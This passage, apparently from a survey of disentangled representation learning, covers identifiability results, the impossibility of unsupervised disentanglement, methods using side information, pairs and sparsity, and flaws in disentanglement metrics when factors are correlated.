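| A separate distortion of each factor | (p³, eˢ) | yes | not always | D = C = I = 1 |
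| An invertible linear mix | (s + p, s − p) | not always | yes | I = E = 1 |

These results require that:

- the code has as many coordinates as there are factors;
- every factor and coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1, which reduces the ambiguity of scale to one of sign;
- the lowest-capacity readout used to compute E is linear;
- a coordinate has zero importance for a factor only if the readout ignores it.

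For nonlinear readouts, the proof also assumes that the readout is invertible and differentiable. If D and C are both 1, each coordinate matters for one factor and each factor depends on one coordinate, so coordinates and factors match one to one. If I is also 1, each factor is an exact function of its coordinate. If E is also 1, that function is linear, and because the factor and the coordinate both have variance 1, it can only keep or flip the coordinate's sign.

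The condition on importances can fail in practice. A coordinate might improve the readout's predictions for some pictures and worsen them for others, so a measure based on average performance gives it zero importance. Eastwood and colleagues warn that this may happen with SAGE, the measure they used for neural networks.

Recovering the factors up to order and scale gives a code that is modular, compact and easy to read. If each factor is also distorted separately, the code stays modular and compact, but an exact linear readout may be impossible. A linear mix of the factors, such as the rotated toy code, satisfies Bengio's 2017 sentence with linear readouts, but every coordinate may depend on every factor. If the true factors satisfy the symmetry definition, so do codes of all three grades, though a distorted code can fail the linear version of that definition. The XOR code belongs to none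 of the grades, because its first coordinate is neither a function of one factor nor a weighted sum of both.

Work on identifiability often reports the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, compute it as follows:

1. Find the correlation between every factor and every coordinate, ignoring signs.
2. Match factors to coordinates one to one so that the sum of the matched correlations is as large as possible.
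3. Average the matched correlations.

For example, suppose size has correlations of 0.7 and 0.6 with two coordinates, and position has correlations of 0.6 and 0.1 with the same two. Matching size to its best coordinate leaves position with 0.1, for an average of 0.4. The other matching gives both factors 0.6, so the MCC is 0.6. The separate and duplicated toy codes have an MCC of 1, the rotated code 0.71 and the XOR code 0.5.

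Joshi and colleagues point out that ordinary correlation tests whether the factors are recovered up to order and scale, while rank correlation also allows smooth distortions of individual factors. They also show that when the factors are highly correlated, MCC can approach 1 even for a code that mixes them.

### Why independence is not enough

Schmidhuber's factorial codes relied on statistical independence to separate the factors. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that independence alone cannot do this. If there are at least two continuous factors and they are independent, so that p(z) = Πᵢ p(zᵢ), then infinitely many invertible functions f mix the factors completely without changing their distribution. For each such function, ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ is nonzero for every i and j almost everywhere,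 so a small change in any factor changes every coordinate of f(z).

The proof constructs f in four steps:

1. Replace each factor by its percentile, which makes it uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each percentile to the corresponding value of a standard bell curve. The factors are now independent Gaussians with equal variance.
3. Rotate them, using a matrix with no zero entries. The cloud of points is round, so its distribution stays the same and the new coordinates are still independent.
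4. Undo the second step and then the first, which gives each coordinate its original distribution.

Suppose size and position are both uniform between 0 and 1, and a picture has size 0.50 and position 0.84. The corresponding Gaussian values are 0 and 1. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives −0.71 and 0.71, which convert back to 0.24 and 0.76. If we increase only the size, to 0.84, both new coordinates change, to 0.50 and 0.92.

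Let g be the program that draws a picture from z. Another program could take the mixed values as its inputs, undo the mixing and then run g. As with the two coin-tossing programs for the toy pictures, a learner trained only on the pictures cannot distinguish the two programs. Any code it learns must be entangled with respect to the inputs of at least one of them.

Researchers in independent component analysis (ICA), which aims to recover independent sources from their mixtures, already had similar results. Locatello and colleagues mainly added an explicit construction in which every coordinate depends on every factor. The construction needs nonlinear functions because rotating independent non-Gaussian factors, without first converting them to Gaussian ones, makes them dependent. This is also why ICA can undo linear mixtures of such factors.

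The theorem covers arbitrary programs, but real data may come from a narrower class. g might also be easier for a network to learn than a program that first undoes a complicated mixing. Locatello and colleagues therefore conclude that learning without labels may still be possible, but that it depends on biases in the method that suit the data. They ran a large experiment to see whether existing methods had such biases.

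### What happened in 12,600 training runs

The experiment compared six VAE variants, including β-VAE, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, on seven image sets. Each method had six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds per strength on each image set, for a total of 12,600 models. A seed determines the random choices in training, such as the network's initial weights. All the models had the same architecture and ten coordinates.

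The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the random seed. In many cases, a lucky run with a poor setting scored higher than an unlucky run with a good one. No method was consistently best.

Locatello and colleagues found no clear relationship between the disentanglement scores and reconstruction error or other measures that need no labels, so these measures could not reliably identify the good runs. They also took the setting that scored best on one dataset and used it on another. It matched or beat a randomly chosen model 59.3% of the time when they measured disentanglement the same way on both datasets, and 54.9% when they used a different score on the second. With a new seed on the original dataset, the figure was 80.7%.

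Part of the trouble may be that the code used in training differs from the one researchers use afterward. In training, the code is a random draw from the encoder's distribution, and the penalties generally reduced the correlation between its coordinates. But researchers normally use the mean of that distribution as the code, and for most methods the correlations between the mean's coordinates grew as the penalty became stronger.

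The scores agreed only partly. All except modularity were strongly correlated on dSprites and two of its variants, but only mildly on the other datasets. The most strongly correlated pairs were the β-VAE and FactorVAE scores, and MIG and D. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, the longer version of the study, gives an example of disagreement. Two models of 3D Shapes looked about equally disentangled when the researchers varied one coordinate at a time, but one had a MIG of 0.66 and a D of 0.77, while the other had a MIG of 0.33 and a D of 0.94.

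Locatello and colleagues also tested Bengio's suggestion that disentangling helps a network learn new tasks. The tasks were to predict each factor from the code with logistic regression or boosted decision trees. On the dSprites variants, models with higher disentanglement scores usually gave more accurate predictions, but the relationship was weak or absent on other datasets such as Cars3D. To measure how efficiently these classifiers used training examples, they divided accuracy after 100 examples by accuracy after 10,000. Models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios.

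This is limited evidence against a general benefit. The methods rarely produced well-disentangled codes, so the study provides little evidence about how useful such codes would be. Predicting the factors also does not require separate coordinates, since a linear readout works just as well on the rotated toy code. *A Sober Look* notes that other studies found benefits in fairness and abstract visual reasoning, where the arrangement of the information matters more.

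### Side information and time

One way around the theorem is to observe an extra variable alongside each data point, such as its class label or the part of a recording it comes from. Khemakhem and colleagues, who call this variable u, assume that the factors are independent once u is known and that their distributions change with u.

A mixing function that leaves the distribution unchanged for one value of u will then usually change it for another. Suppose two Gaussian factors both have a standard deviation of 1 in the first part of a recording, and one of them has a standard deviation of 3 in the second part. If we rotate them by 45 degrees, the new coordinates are independent in the first part but have a correlation of −0.8 in the second. A method that requires independence in both parts can reject the rotated code.

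The guarantee requires a one-to-one generator and enough variation in u. For n Gaussian factors whose means and variances both change with u, enough variation means 2n + 1 values of u that change them in sufficiently different ways. The method then recovers the factors, though their order may differ and each may be separately distorted. If only the means change, the recovered factors can still be a linear mix of the true ones, because independent Gaussians with equal variances stay independent when rotated, whatever the value of u.

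Khemakhem and colleagues built this idea into a VAE called iVAE by letting the expected distribution of the code depend on u. They tested it on artificial time series with five factors and 40 segments, using the segment number as u. iVAE reached an MCC above 0.95, while an ordinary VAE, a β-VAE and a β-TCVAE failed to recover the factors. The data were designed to meet the theorem's conditions, so the test confirms that the method can work under those conditions, but natural recordings may not meet them. The published paper also claimed a guarantee for discrete observations, which the researchers withdrew after finding an error in the proof.

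In time-contrastive learning, an earlier method, a network is trained to identify which time segment each observation came from. To do this perfectly, it has to learn how the factors' distributions differ between segments. But if a single observed variable is enough to identify the segment, the network can classify well without separating the factors. Khemakhem and colleagues deliberately produced this failure, and iVAE avoided it because it has to model the observations themselves.

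### Pairs and interventions

Two nearby video frames often differ in only a few factors; a robot's arm may move, for example, while the lighting and the object stay the same. In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) modeled the second frame as the first with k factors redrawn and the rest unchanged. They proved that knowing k, without knowing which factors changed, is enough to recover the factors up to their order and a separate distortion of each.

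Pairs help because a fully mixed code usually changes in every coordinate when one factor changes, so it cannot reproduce the way real pairs share factor values. The pairs must also be varied enough that, for each factor, there is some chance that it is the only one unchanged in both of two randomly chosen pairs. If size and position always changed together, a code could mix them without anyone noticing. The proof also assumes continuous, independent factors and a smooth, invertible generator.

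In practice k is unknown and varies. Locatello and colleagues' method encodes both pictures and measures how far apart the two encoded distributions are in each coordinate. It treats a coordinate as shared if its distance falls below a threshold halfway between the largest and smallest distances. If the distances are 0.1, 0.2 and 3.0, the threshold is 1.55, so the first two coordinates count as shared. The method replaces each shared pair of distributions with an average before reconstructing the pictures, which forces those coordinates to hold the same value for both.

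This rule is certain to find the right k only if the code is already disentangled, so the theorem does not guarantee that training will succeed. The evidence for the method comes from experiments with over 15,000 models on five datasets. Locatello and colleagues report that the method reliably learned disentangled codes and that they could choose good models without disentanglement labels.

*Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) studies learning from pairs of pictures known to share a particular factor, from labels for some factors, and from comparisons of which of two pictures has the larger value of a factor. Shu and colleagues split disentanglement into two properties. A coordinate is consistent with a factor such as size if holding the coordinate fixed keeps the size fixed, even when the other coordinates change. It is restricted to size if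 changing it alone changes no factor except size.

The toy codes show why both properties are necessary. Suppose a generator uses the coordinates s and "s XOR p". If we hold the first fixed and redraw the second, we get pairs with the same size and unrelated positions, exactly like real pairs that share only their size. The first coordinate is therefore consistent with size, but it isn't restricted to size, because changing it alone also changes position.

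Pairs that share their position would expose this problem, because holding "s XOR p" fixed does not fix the position. Shu and colleagues proved more generally that the whole code is disentangled if every coordinate is consistent with its own factor, or if every coordinate is restricted to its own factor. An experimenter can obtain evidence of restriction by changing one factor and leaving the others alone.

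Their rules also let researchers combine partial evidence. If one set of coordinates is consistent with size and shape, and another with shape and colour, then the coordinate they share is consistent with shape. Researchers can therefore work out which kinds of pairs they need before collecting them.

### Sparse mechanisms

Another approach assumes that each factor directly affects only a few things. *Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (Baumgartner, Lei and colleagues, 2026) applies this assumption to the parameters of physical systems, such as the masses of colliding objects. The learner must find the parameters that explain the differences between observed trajectories.

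Suppose parameter a affects only the first object and parameter b affects only the second. A graph of these effects has two arrows. If a learner instead uses (a + b)/2 and (a − b)/2, each object depends on both numbers, so the graph has four arrows. Requiring the learned graph to have no more arrows than the true one therefore rules out this mixed representation.

This works for a parameter only if no other parameter affects everything that it affects. If a affects both objects and b affects only the second, the learner can replace b with a + b without adding an arrow, so it can recover a but not b. Baumgartner and colleagues proved that, under further assumptions, including that the parameters' effects vary enough, the parameters can be recovered up to their order and a smooth distortion of each one.

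The main addition is to let the graph depend on the state of the system. An object's elasticity, for example, matters only during a collision. A parameter that shares all its effects with another over a whole trajectory may therefore act alone at some moment, which is enough to separate the two. The true number of arrows is not known in advance, so in practice the method penalises arrows while training the model to predict accurately. It recovered the parameters in four simulated settings where the comparison methods did not.

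### Codes from ordinary training

Most networks in use learned without any of these special arrangements. For such networks, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, distinguish two kinds of identifiability. Statistical identifiability means that repeated training runs give the same code up to a simple transformation. Structural identifiability means that the code also matches the factors that produced the data. The first can hold without the second, for example when two runs mix size and position in the same way.

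Nelson and colleagues build on an earlier theorem about the last code before the output in classifiers and GPT-style language models. These networks score each possible answer by taking the dot product of the code with that answer's vector. If two sufficiently varied models give the same probabilities for every input, their codes must be the same up to an invertible linear map. The theorem assumes unlimited data and perfect training.

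Nelson and colleagues extended this to earlier layers and to autoencoders. If the later layers nearly preserve distances and produce the same outputs in every run, then the codes from different runs nearly match after a rotation, a reflection and a shift. The more the later layers stretch or shrink distances, the larger the possible mismatch. In theory, applying ICA to the code can remove most of the remaining ambiguity, leaving only the order and sign of the components undetermined.

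They compared pairs of separately trained models by fitting various maps from one code to the other. The errors below are average distances divided by the code's diameter. ICA is the only method beyond reordering that did not use matched examples to find the rotation.

| Models | Reordering only | ICA | Best rigid map | Best linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, a language model | 0.219 | 0.202 | 0.150 | 0.131 |
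| ResNet-18, an image classifier | 0.382 | 0.312 | 0.206 | 0.175 |

The runs therefore agree more closely than their individual coordinates suggest, but a linear map does not make them identical. ICA achieved 25% of the improvement from the best rigid map for Pythia, 40% for ResNet-18, and nearly 60% for masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of an image.

Matching the true factors takes stronger assumptions. Nelson and colleagues require independent, non-Gaussian factors, perfect reconstruction, and a generator that nearly preserves distances. For example, moving a white square one step to the right changes the same number of pixels wherever the square starts. The distance assumption avoids the impossibility theorem because a generator that first undoes a nonlinear mixing of the factors will generally distort distances. Under these conditions, an autoencoder followed by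 ICA nearly recovers the factors up to order and sign.

In Hsu and colleagues' tests on four image sets, adding ICA to a plain autoencoder raised its average InfoM from 0.39 to 0.65. This is higher than the β-VAE's average but lower than that of QLAE, which the comparison omits. The gain was large on 3D Shapes (0.34 to 0.79) but tiny on MPI3D (0.42 to 0.44). Nelson and colleagues used labels to choose the best training settings, so these figures may overstate what a user without labels should expect.

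They also applied ICA to OpenPhenom, a large masked autoencoder for microscope images of cells. A classifier had to tell whether researchers had disabled a particular gene, based on images from plates it had not seen. For the gene MTOR, the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking, rose from 0.663 to 0.705. Rescaling the code to remove correlations accounted for much of the gain, giving 0.690 without ICA. A random rotation after the rescaling lowered it to 0.679, so the axes that ICA found did help, although nobody knows the true factors of these images.

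Other work seeks guarantees for particular kinds of self-supervised training, in which a network learns from unlabelled data. Nelson and colleagues describe a guarantee for contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar codes to altered versions of the same input. The true factors are guaranteed to be recovered up to a rigid map, but only if the alterations change them equally in every direction, which nobody can check without knowing the factors. *Predictive Self-Supervised Learning Provably Identifies Stochastic Signals under Nuisance* (2026) gives a guarantee for training by prediction when the data contain irrelevant variation, with proofs written in the proof-checking language Lean.

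## Factors that depend on one another

Many strawberries are red and almost no bananas are, so a fruit's type and colour are statistically dependent. Almudévar, Ortega and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Defining and Measuring Disentanglement for non-Independent Factors of Variation* to ask what it means to separate such factors. With a representation that separates them, we could generate a picture of a red banana or avoid mistaking a yellow strawberry for a lemon.

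Many disentanglement scores assume that the factors are independent and can be misleading when they are not. Suppose that large squares tend to be on the right, so that s = p in 90% of the toy pictures. "Small, left" and "large, right" then each have probability 0.45, and the other two pictures each have probability 0.05. Each coordinate of the separate code (s, p) is still an exact copy of one factor, but it now also carries 0.53 bits about the other factor, so MIG falls from 1 to 0.47. Shu and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that even a coordinate that equals its factor violates the usual definition of modularity if that factor is informative about another.

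| Score | Separate, independent factors | Separate, s = p in 90% | Rotated, independent factors | Rotated, s = p in 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIG | 1 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.80 |
| SAP | 1 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.80 |
| InfoC | 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Modularity | 1 | 0.72 | 0 | 0 |
| InfoM | 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |

The rotated code now scores higher than the separate one on all three compactness scores. Its first coordinate, s + p, is 0 or 2 in 90% of the pictures, and either value determines both factors. Its second, s − p, is nearly always 0 and gives little information about them. Each factor therefore seems to occupy one coordinate, and anyone choosing between the two codes by MIG would pick the one that mixes the factors.

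### Conditional independence

Almudévar and colleagues allow a coordinate to carry information about other factors, provided that all of it comes through the coordinate's own factor. Let cⱼ be the coordinate meant for factor zᵢ. The picture x also contains nuisances n, which are variations that don't matter for the task, such as a fruit's shadow. The definition has four properties:

- **Modularity:** I(cⱼ; other factors | zᵢ) = 0. Once we know the factor, the coordinate gives no further information about the other factors.
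- **Invariance to nuisances:** I(cⱼ; n | zᵢ) = 0. The same holds for the nuisances.
- **Compactness:** I(zᵢ; other coordinates | cⱼ) = 0. Once we know the coordinate, the rest of the code gives no further information about the factor.
- **Informativeness**, which they call explicitness: I(zᵢ; x | c) = 0. The picture gives no information about the factor beyond what the whole code gives.

The separate code passes however strongly size and position are correlated, because size determines the first coordinate, which therefore adds no information about position once the size is known. In the rotated code, someone who knows the size can work out the position from s + p, which adds 0.47 bits of information when s = p in 90% of pictures.

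The conditional definition also corrects a fault unrelated to correlation. The usual definition counts the first coordinate of the XOR code as modular, even though that coordinate determines the position once we know the size. When the factors are independent, the coordinate then provides a full bit of information about position, so the conditional definition does not count it as modular.

The same change makes it possible to meet the strict reading of Bengio's 2017 sentence when size and position are correlated, because a function can still return the size without adding any information about position beyond what the size already provides.

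Two theorems reduce the four properties to two. A coordinate is sufficient for a factor if it holds everything the picture reveals about that factor, I(zᵢ; cⱼ) = I(zᵢ; x). This is equivalent to compactness and informativeness together. The encoder computes the code from the picture, and the coordinate is part of the code, so

I(zᵢ; x) ≥ I(zᵢ; c) ≥ I(zᵢ; cⱼ).

If the two ends are equal, both steps are equalities. The first equality is informativeness and the second is compactness.

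A coordinate is minimal if it contains no information about the picture beyond what its factor explains, I(cⱼ; x) = I(cⱼ; zᵢ). Minimality implies modularity and invariance to nuisances. The converse holds only if we consider the other factors and the nuisances jointly, since a coordinate equal to "position XOR nuisance" reveals neither one by itself. Almudévar and Ortega (2026) describe their definition as equivalent to having minimal and sufficient coordinates in the published version of *Rethinking Disentanglement Under Dependent Factors of Variation*.

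The 2024 version estimates both quantities with trained readouts, after rescaling all factors and coordinates to run from 0 to 1:

1. For minimality, train a readout to predict the coordinate from the factor, and measure its error.
2. Train another readout to predict pure random noise from the same factor. Its error shows how badly a readout does when there is nothing to learn.
3. The score is 1 minus the first error divided by the second, or 0 if that is negative.
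4. Take the best factor for each coordinate, then average over coordinates, giving more weight to those that the factors together predict well.

For sufficiency, the readout instead predicts the factor from the coordinate. The final score is a plain average over factors, using the best coordinate for each.

Almudévar and colleagues compared their approach with older scores using similar estimates of modularity and compactness. They built artificial codes for three factors, each between 0 and π. The third factor was either independent of the other two or exactly their average. A clean code stored the cosine of each factor, and a mixed code stored cosines of averages of two factors. Both codes also had a coordinate of pure noise.

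| Score | Clean, independent | Clean, dependent | Mixed, independent | Mixed, dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| Modularity (Ridgeway and Mozer) | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| D | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| New modularity | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| MIG | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| SAP | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.03 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.57 |
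| New compactness | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |

When the factors depend on one another, the FactorVAE score does not distinguish the two codes, and C is higher for the mixed code. D for the clean code drops from 0.99 to 0.10, even though the code has not changed. The new scores stay at 1.00 for the clean code, as they should.

They do change for the mixed code, from about 0.35 to 0.80. Part of this increase is legitimate, because if the third factor is the average of the first two, a coordinate that stores that average is a clean copy of the third factor. But the estimate also rises without such a coincidence. For the rotated toy code, minimality goes from 0 with independent factors to 0.64 when s = p in 90% of pictures, because the size then predicts s + p fairly well. A score of 0.8 on dependent data therefore doesn't mean the same as 0.8 on independent data.

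In a more realistic test, they coloured handwritten digits from 0 to 3 so that the colours depended on the digit. For instance, 80% of zeros were red, but only 20% of ones. They then trained a VAE designed to place the digit, its colour and the background colour in the first three of 64 coordinates. Given only the matching coordinate, a linear classifier identified the digit 99.25% of the time and each colour every time. Changing these coordinates one at a time also changed the generated pictures as intended. Yet the older compactness scores, unlike the new one, were far below their maximum.

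The method needs labels for every factor. It also assumes that the factors are independent given the picture, which rules out a foggy picture that could show either a small square on the left or a large one on the right. There is also little to measure when the factors are strongly correlated. If s = p in 99% of pictures, s + p leaks only 0.08 bits about position once we know the size, and the evidence comes only from the 1% of pictures where s and p differ.

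Conditional independence can also guide training. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) showed that training parts of a code to share no information fails when the factors are correlated, even with labels for all factors, because parts that hold correlated factors must share some information. Minimising conditional mutual information instead gave codes that withstood changes in the correlation. *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (2026) argues for conditioning on underlying "modes" when the data contain hidden correlations. For example, if one person mostly walks fast and another slowly, conditioning on the label "walking" does not remove the link between the movement and the person.

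### What networks learn from correlated data

Tall people tend to have long feet, but we can imagine either measurement changing without the other. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, asked whether VAEs trained on data with correlations like this would separate the two factors or merge them into a general "size". They give several reasons for wanting separation: the correlation may differ in new data, users may want to generate unusual combinations, and a decision about one variable may be unfair if it depends on a protected one.

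A standard VAE assumes that its coordinates are independent, which works against separating correlated factors. If it used the separate toy code, drawing each coordinate independently would produce a small square on the right 25% of the time instead of 5%. In the XOR code, the first coordinate is 1 in 10% of pictures whatever the position is, so independent draws reproduce the data exactly. Träuble and colleagues proved a version of this for continuous factors, showing that a model with independent coordinates can match correlated data perfectly only if its code is entangled. Locatello and colleagues had already shown that a perfect fit doesn't guarantee disentanglement even when the factors are independent.

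Träuble and colleagues trained 4,260 models on versions of 3D Shapes, dSprites and MPI3D in which one pair of factors was correlated. Of these models, 2,880 used the same six VAE methods as Locatello and colleagues. They scaled the two factors to the same range and made their joint probability proportional to exp(−(z₁ − z₂)²/2σ²), so a smaller σ means a stronger correlation. The scores in the table measure how hard it is to separate a pair of factors in the code, and a higher score means the pair is more entangled.

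| Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation | Median of other pairs at σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D Shapes: size and orientation | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| dSprites: orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D: the two joint angles | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The effect is large on 3D Shapes and modest elsewhere. When size and orientation were strongly correlated in 3D Shapes, one coordinate typically followed their joint increase and another held the small deviations from that trend, as in the rotated toy code. Disentanglement scores averaged over all factors did not reveal this, so a researcher has to examine the correlated pair directly.

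The entangled codes still contained useful structure. Träuble and colleagues gave one model pictures with combinations of size and orientation that had practically zero probability in training. The model reconstructed them correctly, and their codes extended the grid formed by the codes of familiar pictures. This suggested that a linear readout might recover the factors, and it largely did. Replacing the two entangled coordinates with the output of a linear regression fitted to 100 labelled examples lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.17 at σ = 0.2, and from 0.26 to 0.10 at σ = 0.4. Linear regression failed when the correlated factors were spread over more than two coordinates, or had no natural order, as with colours.

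Pairs of pictures that differed in a single factor worked even better and needed no labels. Models trained on them often reached a perfect DCI score regardless of the correlation. The pairs followed the same correlation, so when size changed within a pair, it usually changed only slightly. These small changes to one factor at a time were enough for the network to separate size from orientation.

### Ranges that combine freely

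In *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022) looked for a condition that needs neither labels nor pairs. They replaced independence with the weaker assumption that every combination of factor values is possible, however rare. For example, cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand, but a cow can stand on sand. Formally, the support of a distribution is the set of values with nonzero probability, and it is factorised if it contains every combination of the values that the individual factors can take.

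The toy factors and the separate code both meet this condition when s = p in 90% of pictures, since all four pictures still occur. The rotated code does not, because its first coordinate can be 0, 1 or 2 and its second can be −1, 0 or 1, but only four of the nine combinations occur.

Their training penalty, HFS, measures the size of such gaps. For each pair of coordinates in a batch of codes, it forms every combination of the observed values, finds the distance from each combination to the nearest actual code, and takes the largest distance. This is the Hausdorff distance between the two sets. It is 0 for the separate code and 1 for the rotated one, and the correlation doesn't affect it as long as all four pictures appear. The penalty covers only pairs because no realistic dataset contains every combination of many factors. A reconstruction term stops the encoder from removing all gaps by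 giving every picture the same code.

A factorised support does not guarantee disentanglement, since the XOR code and the continuous mixtures in Locatello and colleagues' impossibility proof also have one. Roth and colleagues accept that their method still relies on the natural biases of autoencoders, so the case for it is experimental. They trained over 20,000 models and measured D on test data with uncorrelated factors, which avoids scoring codes on dependent factors. The table gives median values of D for 3D Shapes.

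| Training data | β-VAE | HFS alone | β-VAE with HFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correlation | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| One correlated pair, σ = 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Two pairs, σ = 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Three pairs, σ = 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| One factor correlated with all others, σ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.64 |

Adding HFS helped in every row, and also on dSprites and MPI3D, where the scores were much lower. But it did not remove the effect of correlation. One likely reason is that the assumption holds only in theory at σ = 0.1. Pairing the smallest value of one factor with the largest of the other is then e⁻⁵⁰ times as likely as pairing two equal values, so no dataset would contain an example.

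*Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) reports a smaller drop on similarly correlated versions of 3D Shapes, from a DCI score of 0.84 without correlation to about 0.80 with one, two or three correlated pairs. Its training objective rewards codes whose parts can be recombined in valid ways, so it does not penalise correlation. The drop could be due to chance, because each setting had only three runs and the scores without correlation had a spread of 0.1.

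### When one factor determines another

If statistical independence does not define the factors, they need another definition. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) argues that without further constraints, the idea of latent factors becomes empty once they may be dependent, because several decompositions can then explain the data equally well. In *Mechanistic Independence*, Matthes, Han and Shen (2025) define factors by how they act on the observation. In the toy pictures, correlation changes how often each picture appears but not how the program draws a square of a given size, so it does not affect a definition based on the drawing. Matthes, Han and Shen prove that several conditions of this kind are each enough to identify the subspaces that hold the factors.

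Exact dependence creates a different difficulty, because some factors then cannot vary separately at all. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a circuit in which current flows through a resistor. Sensors record its state, which depends on the ambient temperature T, the resistance R, the current I and the voltage V. Each can be measured separately, but two laws connect them:

R = R₀(1 + α(T − T₀)) and V = IR,

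where R₀ is the resistance at a reference temperature T₀, and α describes how quickly resistance changes with temperature. The circuit therefore has four factors but only two degrees of freedom. Suppose R₀ is 100 ohms at 20°C and α is 0.004 per degree. At 45°C the resistance must be 110 ohms, and a current of 0.1 amperes then requires 11 volts.

A code that stores only T and I loses no information, because they determine the other two values. The same is true of a code that stores only R and V. Whether the voltage coordinate is modular depends on the list of factors. It mixes two factors if the list is T and I, but copies a single factor if V is on the list. Conditional independence does not settle which list to use, because applying it also requires a list. With all four factors on the list, the code (T, I) fails the sufficiency test for V even though it loses no information, because neither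 coordinate alone determines the voltage.

Joshi and colleagues conclude that a description using all four factors is correct at one level of detail, and one using only T and I is correct at another. The right level depends on the task, and nobody can determine it from the code. For example, someone choosing a fuse needs the current, while someone checking for overheating needs the temperature. A network that learns from the sensors without labels is not given Ohm's law, so a coordinate that follows the voltage represents a real factor, even though the current and the resistance determine the voltage.

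## How far the scores can be trusted

A disentanglement score can be misleading when the factors are correlated, when its formula rewards the wrong codes, when its readout misses a relationship, or when there are too few samples to estimate it. Researchers have found many of these problems by scoring codes whose quality they already knew.

### Codes that get the wrong score

Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke, in *How Not to Measure Disentanglement*, asked two things of a score: that it be high for every code with the property it measures, and low for every code without it. Of the five scores they studied, only MIG met both conditions. Their counterexamples include the following:

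- D is only 0.60 for a code with 11 factors and 11 coordinates in which each coordinate has 80% of its importance for its own factor and 2% for each of the others.
- D is 0.957 for a code with two factors whose second coordinate has hardly any importance for either, so that the second factor is almost lost. Because D weights coordinates by importance, the useless one barely lowers it.
- The FactorVAE score is a perfect 1 for a code whose three coordinates all mix three factors. The first is 0.5z₁ + 0.4z₂ + 0.5z₃, which gives two of the factors equal weight.
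- SAP is 0.32 for a code that stores the 15th power of each factor in its own coordinate, because a linear readout misses much of the relationship.

Some of these failures are more serious than others. A D of 0.957 is misleading only on its own, because the informativeness score reported with it would reveal the missing factor. The FactorVAE score has no accompanying score of this kind. MIG passed as a measure of compactness but not of modularity, and the argument for it assumes that mutual information is known exactly. When Joshi and colleagues estimated MIG from samples, it was only about 0.8 for codes that held each factor in its own coordinate.

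Carbonneau and colleagues also generated codes from formulas, usually with eight factors and 20,000 samples, so that they could vary one property at a time. In one experiment, each coordinate was (1 − α)zᵢ + αzᵢ₊₁, which at α = ½ is an even mixture of two factors. The β-VAE score was still perfect at that point, because each factor affects a different pair of coordinates and a classifier can learn the pairs. Some other scores fell to 0, the same value they would give if every coordinate mixed all eight factors. D distinguishes the two cases, since it is 0.67 when importance is split evenly between two of the eight factors and 0 when it is split evenly among all eight.

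In another experiment, a perfect code was gradually replaced with noise. With a lasso readout, D and C stayed above 0.3 even when the code was pure noise. The lasso's penalty leaves a few arbitrary weights, and D and C are calculated by comparing these weights, whether or not the readout predicts anything.

In another test, the code was perfect but only some of its factors were measured, as is usual with real data. IRS, MIG-sup and the modularity score fell because coordinates that held unmeasured factors looked like noise.

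These differences affect which models people choose. Carbonneau and colleagues trained β-VAEs with 36 settings on Cars3D and on SmallNORB, a set of photographs of toys, and ranked the models by each score. The rankings often agreed only weakly, and some were negatively correlated. The researchers recommended DCI with a random forest as the best all-round choice, though it was the slowest to compute.

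### Information spread over several coordinates

Mahon, Sha and Lukasiewicz (2024), in *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics*, identified two further flaws. First, most scores find the best coordinate for each factor separately, so they may match one coordinate to two factors. The 2023 preprint gives an example with squares and circles that are blue or yellow. One coordinate is 0 for a blue square, 1 for a yellow circle and random for blue circles and yellow squares, while the other coordinate is noise. The first coordinate therefore predicts both colour and shape with 75% accuracy.

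If the noisy coordinate instead predicted the shape with 70% accuracy, the code would be better, but MIG, SAP and DCI would all drop. MIG would fall from 0.19 to 0.13, because the gap between the two coordinates for shape would shrink. The problem also occurs in trained networks. In a β-TCVAE trained on 3D Shapes, the usual method matched size and colour to the same coordinate. Mahon and colleagues instead match factors to coordinates one to one, as MCC does.

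The other flaw is that examining coordinates one at a time misses information that several of them hold jointly. Suppose a toy code has three coordinates, s, p and "s XOR p", where s is the size. MIG and SAP are both 1, because s is the only coordinate that carries information about the size on its own. But if s is deleted, the other two together still determine the size.

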